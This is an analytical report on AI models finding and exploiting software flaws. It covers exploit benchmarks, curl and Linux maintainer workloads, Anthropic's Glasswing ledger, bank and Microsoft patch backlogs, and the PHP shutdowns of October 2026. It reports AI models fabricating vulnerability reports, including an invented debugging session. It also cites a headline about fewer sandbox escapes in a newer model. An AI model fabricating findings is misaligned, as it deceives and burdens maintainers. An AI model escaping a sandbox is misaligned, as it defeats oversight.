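Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, has a stronger case on severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Maintainers may be lenient about their own code, but Anthropic reported a similar gap in May. Reviewers had by then checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be that severe. In an earlier sample of 198 reports, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the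 model's severity rating in 89% of cases, but the larger samples suggest that the model often overrates severity.

### Tests of finding and exploiting

Finding a flaw and building a working exploit for it are different skills, and most of the published tests measure exploit building. Two of the four tests in the table are Anthropic's. Academic researchers built the other two in 2026, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

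| Test | What the model had to work with | Successes by Claude Opus 4.6 | Successes by Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | About 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 projects, with no flaw supplied | 0 | 10 |
| Firefox 147 | Flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the browser's JavaScript engine | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitBench | 41 fixed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome | 0 | 21 |
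| ExploitGym | 898 fixed flaws in open-source projects, V8 and the Linux kernel | 15 | 157 |

Success here means taking control of the program or running unauthorised code. In ExploitBench a computer scored the results automatically, and the test's builders verified the transcripts Anthropic sent them. In ExploitGym each attempt had a two-hour limit. The main ExploitGym results come from runs with some standard defences switched off, so a real attacker would have a harder job. But many of the 898 flaws probably can't lead to code execution. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assumes that about 65% can, in which case Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable ones.

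The Firefox result of 181 against 2 is less impressive than it looks. *Firefox 147*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's test document, reports that with the two easiest bugs removed, Mythos Preview still had some success in 85.2% of attempts but achieved full code execution in only 4.4%. Most of the complete exploits therefore seem to have come from those two bugs. The test also covered only the JavaScript engine, and an attacker would usually need further flaws to break out of the browser's protective layers.

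In another test, Mythos Preview tried to build exploits for recently patched flaws. It produced eight exploits from 21 flaws in an operating system kernel, taking at most about 5.7 hours for each, and eight more from 18 Firefox patches, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Because it failed on most of the flaws, Silvanovich's advice to treat the time from patch to exploit as zero is too pessimistic for the typical patch, but it is still a sensible rule because defenders can't tell in advance which patches a model will manage to exploit.

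The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models. Mythos Preview completed the Cooling Tower simulation, which no other model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

### Epoch AI's review

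In June 2026 Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen security tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

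Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. No public test of flaw-finding was still hard enough to separate the best models. Serious CVEs from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but those organisations had also begun spending far more on looking for flaws. Project Glasswing alone offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

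The software library curl allowed a rare comparison between Mythos and earlier tools, because its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI scanners. Mythos reported five flaws, and the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Epoch AI counts the other four as false alarms, though Garrity describes one of them as a real bug with no security consequences. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more flaws than the earlier tools, or more advanced ones. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so few flaws may have been left to find.

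Epoch AI concluded that the main advantages of Mythos Preview in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Garrity later collected ratings from maintainers that cast some doubt on the advantage in judging severity. But the volume of patches could grow quickly even if Mythos were no better than existing models at finding flaws, because companies could find many more just by running existing models on more code.

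Anthropic's later models have improved on these results, at first slightly. In a private Anthropic test on open-source code, Claude Mythos 5 caused a crash in 80% of cases, compared with 76.7% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across its internal security tests. The company released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three days before the first of the outages, and reported that it was better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

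Other companies' models are close behind or ahead, depending on the test. The evaluation company Vals AI asked models to break into a fictional company. 凤凰网 reports that a restricted OpenAI model reached 81% of the goals and a freely available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek reached 73%. Limiting access to one model therefore can't keep attackers from getting this ability for long.

### Firefox and OpenAI's total

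Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw. Mozilla assumes that somebody could exploit such a flaw with enough effort, and doesn't usually build an exploit to check.

*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Before Mythos found the 271 flaws, Mozilla had built a system for running many searches at once and sorting the results, so the increase from 22 to 271 doesn't measure the difference between the models. That system had already found serious flaws using Opus 4.6. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across its April releases, compared with a typical 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

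These fixes barely affected the CVE total because Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally. It put 316 of those fixed in Firefox 150 under three CVE numbers.

OpenAI counts more than 1,300 flaws that its own staff and outside researchers have found in open-source software since May. The total shows that many people can find flaws with these models, but the models' efficiency can't be judged without the number of searches, false alarms and severe flaws.

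### The Java flaw

On 17 November the security start-up Calif published details of Java4Shell, a flaw in the most widely used version of the software that runs Java programs. In some cases an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server without a password. Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026) reports that the researcher Quang Luong found it in an hour and built a first working exploit in two more. Using the AI model cost under $200 in total. TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber.

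The $200 doesn't include Luong's time or training. Calif calls its method "part human, part AI", and its researchers first built tools and strategies for the AI agents, which the agents used. Luong's colleague Jenish Rakholiya took another three or four days to make the exploit reliable. Rakholiya knew little about Java's internals and thought the work would have taken weeks without AI, but said that people who already have professional skills gain the most.

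The flaw is serious, but it affects only certain processors, and attackers need a separate exploit for each application. Calif demonstrated attacks on several common products in their default settings. In *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention*, Otto (2026) found no reports of real attacks as of the evening of 17 November.

Fixing the flaw took much longer than finding it. Calif told Oracle, which maintains Java, in October. Government agencies and four large technology companies helped coordinate the fixes, and Oracle released its patch on the afternoon of 17 November. The outages at Microsoft, the FAA and JPMorgan came before that, so installing the public patch cannot have caused them. Apple and some government agencies already knew about the flaw and could have started work on it before the release, but neither Otto nor TechSpot links any such work to an outage.

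### Whether AI can write the fixes

A crash is good evidence that something is wrong with a program, but no single test can prove that a patch is right. A model can change the code, rerun the input that caused the crash and run the project's usual tests. If everything passes, the patch has blocked one known route to the flaw without breaking anything the tests cover, but another input may still reach the same flaw.

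The best-known early trial was the AI Cyber Challenge, which Team Atlanta won. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it to see whether automated systems could find and patch flaws without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems in the August 2025 final found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them. Planted flaws make patches easier to judge, because the organisers know exactly what is wrong.

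Compagna (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, reports a much less encouraging result for Claude Fable 5. The model attempted 200 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. Its code passed the functional tests, which check that the program does its job, in 59.8% of the tasks, but passed the security tests in only 19.0%. Even if every secure solution also worked, more than two-thirds of the working solutions were insecure, and a team that ran only functional tests would have accepted them.

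The 19.0% is a poor estimate of how often AI-written patches fail in practice. Compagna calls the tasks both "vulnerability-fixing" and "coding", and writing a new feature securely is a different job from repairing a known flaw. The model also ran out of time unusually often, and Fable's safeguards against cybersecurity misuse may have interfered. Endor Labs sells security tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The gap between the two scores is still a good reason to test security separately.

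Evidence from working software is mostly favourable but carefully chosen. On 6 April a new Calif employee used Claude to find and fix a flaw in radare2, a tool for analysing programs. Lam (2026) writes in *Discovering a 0-Day in Zero Day* that the flaw was reported at 2:48 p.m., a fix was proposed an hour later, and the fix was accepted by 5 p.m. Anthropic reports that 2,100 vulnerabilities were patched with Opus 4.7, but not how many of those patches later needed correction.

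Larger repairs still take people a long time. After Calif used AI agents to find a serious flaw in PHP, engineers from several organisations spent weeks on a patch that changed about 200 files. They coordinated the work through daily calls while keeping the flaw secret. A model may be able to draft many of those changes, but the engineers still have to agree that the whole patch is safe to release.

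### Average yield

Carlini and colleagues report that the run that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD cost under $50. They add that this price makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. The full search took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. If there were about 50 findings in total, the average cost was around $400 each.

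Calif's $200 figure has the same problem, because the company doesn't say how many other searches found nothing important. Suppose 50 teams each spend $200 searching a different program, and only one finds a critical flaw. That team can truthfully report a cost of $200, although the 50 teams spent $10,000 in total. The other 49 have little reason to publish their results.

The open-source test in the table comes closer to showing an average result because it includes failed attempts. Mythos Preview made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points. It caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds, about one for every twelve attempts, and took full control of a program about once in every 700 attempts. Anthropic chose the projects from a collection that volunteers and companies already fuzz heavily, so the rates might be higher for less carefully tested software.

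The yield from a bank's own software could be higher or lower. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because a tool can confirm them automatically. In an old payment program, the worst flaw might be a missing permission check that lets one customer see another's account. The program wouldn't crash, so somebody who knows the bank's rules would have to decide whether the model had found a flaw or an intended feature. To estimate the yield for such software, researchers would have to choose a sample of programs in advance, give each the same budget and publish every result, including searches that found nothing.

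## What open-source maintainers' records show

Open-source maintainers have to read whatever reports people send them, and a few projects publish what they received and what they decided about it. Those records are a good check on how many AI-found flaws are real and how much work each one takes, because researchers who publish a test can leave out the searches that found nothing.

### curl

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, the data-transfer software that Mythos scanned in May, and estimates it has thirty billion installations. For years the project paid people who reported genuine vulnerabilities. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg counted 477 reports under this scheme, about six a month.

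During 2025, curl's scheme for paying for vulnerability reports attracted a flood of reports that AI models had made up. Stenberg (2026) examined one of them in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk from 6 October. The report described a flaw in a function that doesn't exist and included a fabricated debugging session for a crash that never happened. Curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026.

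Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring. Accurate reports have replaced them in much larger numbers. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. In recent months, every report has involved AI to some extent.

| Reports to curl | Volume | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
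|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the bounty scheme | About 6 a month | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| 2026, before November | More than 30 a month in May | 15–16% in April | About 43% | About 41% |
| Anthropic's batch of 5 November | 45 at once | 11% | 80% | 9% |

By April, curl was receiving five times as many reports and confirming nearly the same share of them as vulnerabilities, so the number of vulnerabilities also rose about fivefold. Stenberg expected that month that curl would publish close to 50 in 2026. He reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project has since confirmed 81.

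Accurate reports also take longer to handle than invented ones. A maintainer can reject a report after finding that the function it describes doesn't exist, but has to understand a real bug before deciding whether an attacker could use it. In the talk, Stenberg said this takes "hours to days per issue". Several members of curl's security team usually take part in the assessment, and the AI-written reports are hundreds of lines long.

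Most of the confirmed flaws are minor. The main exception is a flaw that Luna Tong at Anthropic found in September using the company's new OSS Scanner. It could let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading a file to it. Stenberg thinks a crash is much more likely than a successful attack, but the maintainers still shortened their release cycle from eight weeks to six. The 14 October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

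Curl then signed up for regular scans, and on 5 November Anthropic sent it 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The false-alarm rate for this batch is therefore 89% if only vulnerabilities count as hits, and 9% if any real bug does. Critics of Anthropic tend to use the first definition, which is fairer here because Anthropic labelled all 45 as vulnerabilities. But curl had recently raised its threshold for minor vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 might have qualified a few months earlier. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks Anthropic labels bugs as vulnerabilities much too readily, and he may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

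### Node.js and the Linux kernel

The maintainers of Node.js, which many companies use to run JavaScript on their servers, had fixed 50 vulnerabilities in 2026 by late October, more than in any earlier full year. In February they received 4.6 times the usual number of reports, according to 凤凰网. That was before the quality of reports to curl improved, so the February figure may include many junk reports. The 50 fixes are better evidence because the maintainers had confirmed each flaw. One maintainer, Matteo Collina, was working seven days a week and leaving AI agents to continue overnight.

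The Linux kernel's CVE count was far larger, approaching 2,000 per release by September, and its maintainers described themselves as "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) describes a graph of the steep rise shared by Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer. Because Linux gives CVE numbers to many ordinary-looking bug fixes, the graph is a better guide to the maintainers' workload than to the danger for users.

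Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still approves its releases, in August called oversized test versions a "new normal" and attributed the volume of fixes to reviews by AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. In his November notes on Linux 7.4-rc2, an early test version, he suggested that the worst might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

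Linus Torvalds found the number of AI-assisted fixes to the Linux kernel encouraging, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026). Fikar's *Linus Torvalds již vidí světlo na konci tunelu* reports that one reason for his optimism was that most fixes were only a line or two long. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, another was that AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports in BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users.

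These are reasons to think each bug now takes maintainers less work, but they don't show that fewer bugs are arriving. Short fixes don't prove the bugs are minor either, since a one-line size check can fix a serious vulnerability. The size of 7.4-rc2 is weak evidence of a trend, because Torvalds had held some code over from the previous test version.

A reviewer of the kernel's memory-management code drew the opposite conclusion that month and stepped back from the job, complaining of time wasted on poor AI-written patches and warning that "we're only at the start of this", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. An AI-written patch can save someone the work of writing a fix and still add to the reviewer's work. BPF may also be getting better patches than memory management.

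Outside Linux, maintainers mostly expect the flood of reports to continue. In late October, Stenberg didn't expect it to ease for several months, and Collina expected it to become ten times worse. But Stenberg said in his talk that new findings tend to be less serious and that the reports will "probably" slow down eventually. Anthropic alone still had tens of thousands of candidate vulnerabilities that no maintainer had seen. There is some evidence that the remaining flaws are getting less serious, but very little that the number of reports has peaked.

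### Anthropic's ledger

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of 2 November. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked fixed, so about 4% of the reported flaws were marked fixed. VulnCheck also gives a rate of 0.6% by dividing the 217 by all 37,966 candidates, but that total includes candidates that maintainers hadn't been told about and so couldn't fix.

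Anthropic's dashboard for the same programme lists 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as patched, or about 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while the 217 are those with the status "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic reveals a project's name only after the secrecy period ends, and Garrity could name the projects behind all 202 entries marked fixed in September, so the ledger probably gives an entry that status only after that period.

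This difference matters most for VulnCheck's claim that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes since September. On the dashboard, the number of patched flaws rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from 421 to 629.

Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared, but it had already explained the low numbers elsewhere. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company says it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings. According to the dashboard, the number of patches is a lagging indicator because patches take a long time to create.

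The lag strongly affects the percentage fixed. In September the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws and 2,096 reported but not marked fixed, so 8.8% were fixed. By November the number of fixed flaws had risen slightly, but the number reported had more than doubled, so the share fell to 4.3%. More than half the reports were new since September, so maintainers had had at most two months to respond to them.

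Not all the unpatched flaws were reported recently, though. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, of which 97 had fixes. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, about 60% of them would still have lacked a known patch more than five months later. Excluding duplicates would lower that share to about half, if they were as common among the early reports as in the whole ledger. Some maintainers may have decided that a report needed no fix, but 90 days was too short for many of the others.

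Whichever count is right, only released patches could have contributed to the outages. Maintainers released 629 over about seven months, fewer than half the number of fixes in Microsoft's October release.

#### Duplicates

The ledger also has 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Anthropic marks a finding as a "duplicate" when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own. The count rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, after a clean-up of Anthropic's records. VulnCheck instead takes the duplicates as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them. Garrity did find 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, but the duplicate count doesn't measure such cases.

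That explanation reflects poorly on Anthropic, because it had already sent many of the duplicates to maintainers and lowered its total of reported flaws after it noticed them. In October the company said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for everything in bulk, but the November dashboard lists only 3,225 sent directly. If the clean-up explains most of that drop, about a third of those reports were duplicates or later had to be withdrawn.

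### How a backlog grows

Each week, the queue grows by the number of reports that arrive minus the number maintainers can handle. The number they can handle is the hours they have that week divided by the hours each report takes.

Curl received seven reports in one April week and eventually confirmed one of them, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. Stenberg typically works 50 hours a week, and in May he was spending almost all his time on security reports. If his 50 hours were the only time available, curl could keep up with seven reports a week only if they took an average of about seven hours or less. He estimates that a report takes "hours to days," a range that includes times both below and above seven hours.

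| Hours per report | Reports handled in 50 hours | Weekly growth of the queue | Queue after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5 | None | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 52 |
| 16 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 101 |

Only the seven reports and the 50 hours come from curl's records. Other maintainers add more hours, though several of them often work on the same report. A small change in the time per report can determine whether maintainers can keep up, so the extra time spent reading long-winded reports matters.

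curl's maintainers seem to have kept their security queue under control by neglecting other work. They refused all vulnerability reports in July, which gave them time to review a backlog of proposed changes. Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The break probably postponed some of the security work, since people could save their reports for August. The next release fixed nine vulnerabilities in curl, and the one after that fixed 22.

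Requiring every report to include a tested fix would help less than one might expect. Reports to curl rarely contain fixes, but Stenberg says the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. If a report takes ten hours, including two to write the fix, and checking a supplied fix takes one hour, the rule would cut the total to nine hours and let curl handle 5.6 reports a week. With seven still arriving each week, after 26 weeks the queue would reach about 38 reports instead of 52.

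The rule would help more if it discouraged people from reporting bugs. If a third of the reports stopped coming, only 4.7 would arrive each week and the queue would shrink. But AI makes it easy to attach a patch, as it already has with a "reproducer", a small program that triggers the bug. Stenberg says reproducers used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now take a prompt or two.

Many of the attached patches would also need repair. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that two leading models rarely produced a fully successful patch for six complex flaws. Anthropic's November batch included patches for several findings. A few were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to work out the fix themselves. A project would also have to make exceptions, because no responsible maintainer would reject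 a report of a dangerous flaw just because it lacked a patch.

### How typical these projects are

In April, Stenberg asked other maintainers on Mastodon whether they were seeing the same rise in good reports, and people from 27 other projects said yes. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers unhappy about a surge in reports were more likely to answer. Most of the projects he lists are also well known, including Firefox, Python and Git.

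Curl is unusual even among these. Several developers work on it full time, paying customers support them, and AI tools had already prompted more than 200 bug fixes before Mythos scanned it. A smaller project probably attracts fewer reports, because researchers gain more from finding a flaw in famous software. But if nobody has scanned its code before, the first search may find more serious flaws, and the only maintainer may have just a few hours a week to handle them. At ten hours a report, someone with five hours a week would fall behind if reports arrived more than once every two weeks.

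Anthropic's reports had reached 680 projects by November, an average of about seven each. Maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of the reports, or 29%. Some of those were recent, but others may have gone to maintainers who were overwhelmed or had abandoned the software. Such maintainers are unlikely to publish statistics, so the available records probably overstate how well open-source maintainers can cope.

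Cornelißen's own scanning service did much better on a small scale. It reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and maintainers fixed 80% of them. Cornelißen, who has an obvious interest in the comparison, credits the result to checking every finding and preparing a reproducible demonstration before reporting it. That checking also takes time, which limits how many flaws the service can report.

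## What companies and agencies say about the workload

Large organisations rarely publish their queues of unfixed flaws, so most evidence of strain comes from leaks, interviews and emergencies too public to hide. An organisation should be called "overwhelmed" only if an outsider could observe it missing deadlines, falling further behind on fixes, dropping other work or shutting systems down. Hiring and spending are weaker signs, because an organisation that adds enough people may be keeping up.

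### Microsoft's SharePoint backlog

In mid-May 2026, dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers met to discuss the flaws Claude Mythos Preview was finding in the company's code. The model was finding them faster than Microsoft could patch them, and a manager described "a mad dash" to close the gap. Renee Dudley of the non-profit newsroom ProPublica viewed the slides and a recording of the meeting. This is unusually good evidence because the engineers were talking to each other and didn't need to reassure customers or lawmakers.

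The slides gave figures for SharePoint, which companies and governments use to store and share documents. Mythos had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in it in April alone, and more in the first half of May. According to the presentation, the SharePoint staff would "be busy for months", fixing the critical flaws first, turning to the important ones in August, and then starting on roughly 300 "moderate" ones. On that plan, an important flaw found on the last day of April would wait at least 93 days. Outside finders usually allowed 90 days, but that limit didn't apply because Microsoft had found the flaws itself.

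The engineers were working to a different deadline, 31 May, which engineering manager Hans Andersen told them was "considered the day when the rest of the world will have caught up". Microsoft was therefore planning to leave the important SharePoint flaws open for at least two months after it expected attackers to be able to find them. That estimate was close, as Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, on 9 June. A Microsoft spokesperson later played down the significance of 31 May.

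The backlog went beyond SharePoint. According to another document, Microsoft 365, Teams and the Copilot AI tool had hundreds of critical or important flaws, most of them still unpatched in mid-May. Microsoft's backlog was clearly growing that spring, but it is less clear whether it still had one in November. The company would not tell Dudley how many of the flaws it had fixed since the meeting. Its monthly releases then grew to more than 1,400 fixes in October, which could mean that its teams were catching up or still finding new flaws. April's rate may not have lasted, because a first scan of old code finds decades of accumulated mistakes.

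The strain had causes besides AI. ProPublica had previously reported that the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws, was short of staff long before Mythos. Former employees said that Microsoft treated patching as a cost and preferred to put its best engineers on new products.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, thinks Microsoft should do even more. He told Dudley that an attacker can combine four minor flaws into a serious one, so the company should work on flaws of every severity at once. One of the few low- or moderate-severity flaws in July's release was already under attack, which gives his argument some support. But following his advice would have added the 300 moderate flaws to the SharePoint team's immediate work. Nguyen also advises Anthropic, which gains when companies take its model's findings seriously.

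A July change to the gateway servers caused Microsoft's outage in November. The SharePoint staff were struggling to write patches, but that did not cause the outage.

### Staff and spending at the banks

Banks have to fix their own programs and also install other companies' patches. By May, several of the largest American banks were using Mythos to look for flaws. People familiar with the work told Reuters (*Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*, 2026) that the model was finding between several hundred and several thousand flaws of low to moderate severity, and that it was good at combining minor flaws into a serious one. They said that in some cases banks were patching flaws within days that they might previously have left for weeks.

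Two of these people warned that banks might have to take systems offline more often. Reuters published the warning on 13 May, six months before the outages, so it can't have been an excuse for them and is better evidence of a real strain than anything bankers said afterwards. But the sources were describing planned interruptions, which they expected banks to arrange with as little disruption as possible, and the failure that affected JPMorgan's customers in November was unplanned. The same story names JPMorgan as a launch partner in Project Glasswing, so the bank had probably been fixing flaws found by Mythos for months by then. That makes a faulty security patch a more plausible cause, but doesn't show that one caused the outage.

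Bank of America has given the most detail. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC in October that the bank had hired 1,000 contractors in the second quarter "to help us do the patching work", according to Slashdot's *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws* (2026). They joined about 3,000 people already working in that area and were still there in mid-October. CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026) reports that the bank wanted help because it feared it could not deal quickly with everything Mythos had found. The bank does not expect to need the contractors long term.

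The cost is much less certain than the headcount. Slashdot's summary puts the patching effort at "hundreds of millions of dollars" in the third quarter. Kobie (2026), in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*, reports that Moynihan's figure was a "couple hundred million plus" and also covered work on the bank's controls against money laundering. US regulators had just penalised the bank nearly $2 billion over those controls, so that work may have been expensive. Moynihan did not say how the money was split between the two. If all $200 million had gone to the contractors, each would have cost $200,000 for three months. If we assume a more ordinary $50,000 each, the contractors would have cost $50 million in total.

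Moynihan's bank enlarged its team by a third, which shows that it thought it had too few staff of its own. No large bank has published how many patches it installed late or how many flaws it still has to fix, so it is unclear whether the enlarged team fell behind. An unnamed source at a major bank told Reuters in November only that a lot of work remained.

After the November outages, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, began questioning lenders. A second unnamed source told Reuters that the regulator wanted to assess the impact and had asked about increased communication with customers, according to The Straits Times. Neither topic concerns patching, and a regulator would ask about both after any large failure, so the inquiries are poor evidence that it suspected a patch. However, its examiners can demand a bank's internal records, so they may eventually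 learn more about JPMorgan's software bug than the bank has told the public.

John Cosgrove, who runs Walden Advisory, told Reuters that banks had used AI to cut costs and had built up a "technical deficit", which the speed of AI-driven change then exposed. He sells advice on this kind of problem and offered no figures, but he and ProPublica, in its reporting on Microsoft, both describe organisations that had economised on maintenance before the surge in AI-found flaws.

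### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The best public record of organisations under this pressure comes from Europe. On 21 October, the month before the American outages, operators there shut down government websites because of two flaws in the web language PHP. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, and an attacker might use them to run code on a server without logging in.

OpenAI said that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to find one of the two flaws, and the security firm Wiz independently found both, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Without a Global Internet Outage* (2026). In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) writes that researchers had noticed several worrying PHP bugs in 2024 that went unfixed because nobody could exploit them at the time. According to Whittaker, Calif then used AI to build working exploits, which made those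 old bugs dangerous.

#### A warning before the patch

The people preparing the fix coordinated it in secret for months so that the largest web hosts could protect themselves first. Some governments also learned of the flaws early. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard about them from an international partner, according to a government letter to parliament, 1848.nl's *Kwetsbaarheden in Hypertext Preprocessor (PHP)* (2026).

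Everyone else heard on Tuesday 20 October, when PHP's developers announced two critical flaws and urged users to update as soon as a fix came out (The Jerusalem Post's *Vulnerabilities in PHP programming leave websites scrambling for fix*). CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) gives the release time of the fix as 14:00 UTC on Wednesday, or 4 p.m. in the Netherlands. For most of a working day, European operators knew that attackers might be able to take over their servers but had no patch to install.

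Whittaker thinks the secret was largely kept, but Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that details leaked before the planned disclosure. Both may be right if the details stayed secret for months and leaked only near the end.

The justice minister later told parliament that the NCSC had advised organisations to consider whether to take their systems offline (Van Weel, 2026, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Kathmann*). Many took them offline, including the NCSC itself. By early afternoon on Wednesday, Dutch operators had shut the sites of parliament, the data protection authority, the government portal MijnOverheid and DigiD, which residents use to log in to government websites. The news agency ANP also took some of its systems offline (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Government websites taken offline over hacking vulnerabilities*). Finland suspended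 online public services and Oxford City Council closed its website (Xinhua, 2026, *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe*). The European Patent Office closed its main site and several portals.

EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders' Patch Window* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, reports that some operators judged they could not install patches before attackers might strike. Most of them could not have installed the patch before 4 p.m. because it wasn't yet available to them. PHP's developers also warned that only updating gave complete protection.

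These closures are the clearest case of AI-found flaws taking public services offline. The operators shut their systems down on purpose and restored them by installing the patch, which is almost the opposite of what Wall Street executives and the NSA reportedly described to Congress.

#### How quickly operators installed the fix

Some of the largest services recovered the same day. The DigiD website was working again by 8:43 p.m., less than five hours after the fix came out, though a few other sites run by the same government agency were still down (Nieuws.nl, *Website DigiD weer toegankelijk*, 2026). The European Patent Office began restoring its services after installing the patches (EconoTimes, *PHP Flaws Put Dutch Government and European Patent Office Sites Offline*, 2026). On Thursday the Dutch data protection authority was still offline, and the web host Yourhosting was switching its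 systems back on "step by step" (PowNed, *Geen 'actief misbruik' van PHP-lek volgens NCSC, diverse websites toch nog offline*, 2026).

The best measurement comes from local government. Hartholt (2026) reports in *Tientallen gemeentelijke websites nog kwetsbaar na groot PHP-lek* that within two days of the fix, the Dutch radio station BNR had checked more than 900 municipal websites and found over 50, or between 5% and 6%, that might still be vulnerable. The share among sites that needed the patch must be higher, because some of the 900 presumably don't use PHP. If 70% of them do, which is close to the worldwide share, about 8% of the sites that needed the patch might still have lacked it. BNR had no patching product to sell, which is an advantage of this check. But the check may have overcounted, since a site that shows an old version number may have received the fix separately.

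This is fast for an emergency patch, but Dutch municipalities were responding to a national alarm and had their own minister's attention. Patching was slower elsewhere. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that millions of websites and servers remained unpatched, and Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell that it had installed. Typing the update command was probably the shortest part of the job. PHP comes built into many other products, so an organisation can depend on it without having chosen it. An accurate list of their own software would have saved these operators much more time than AI-written patches.

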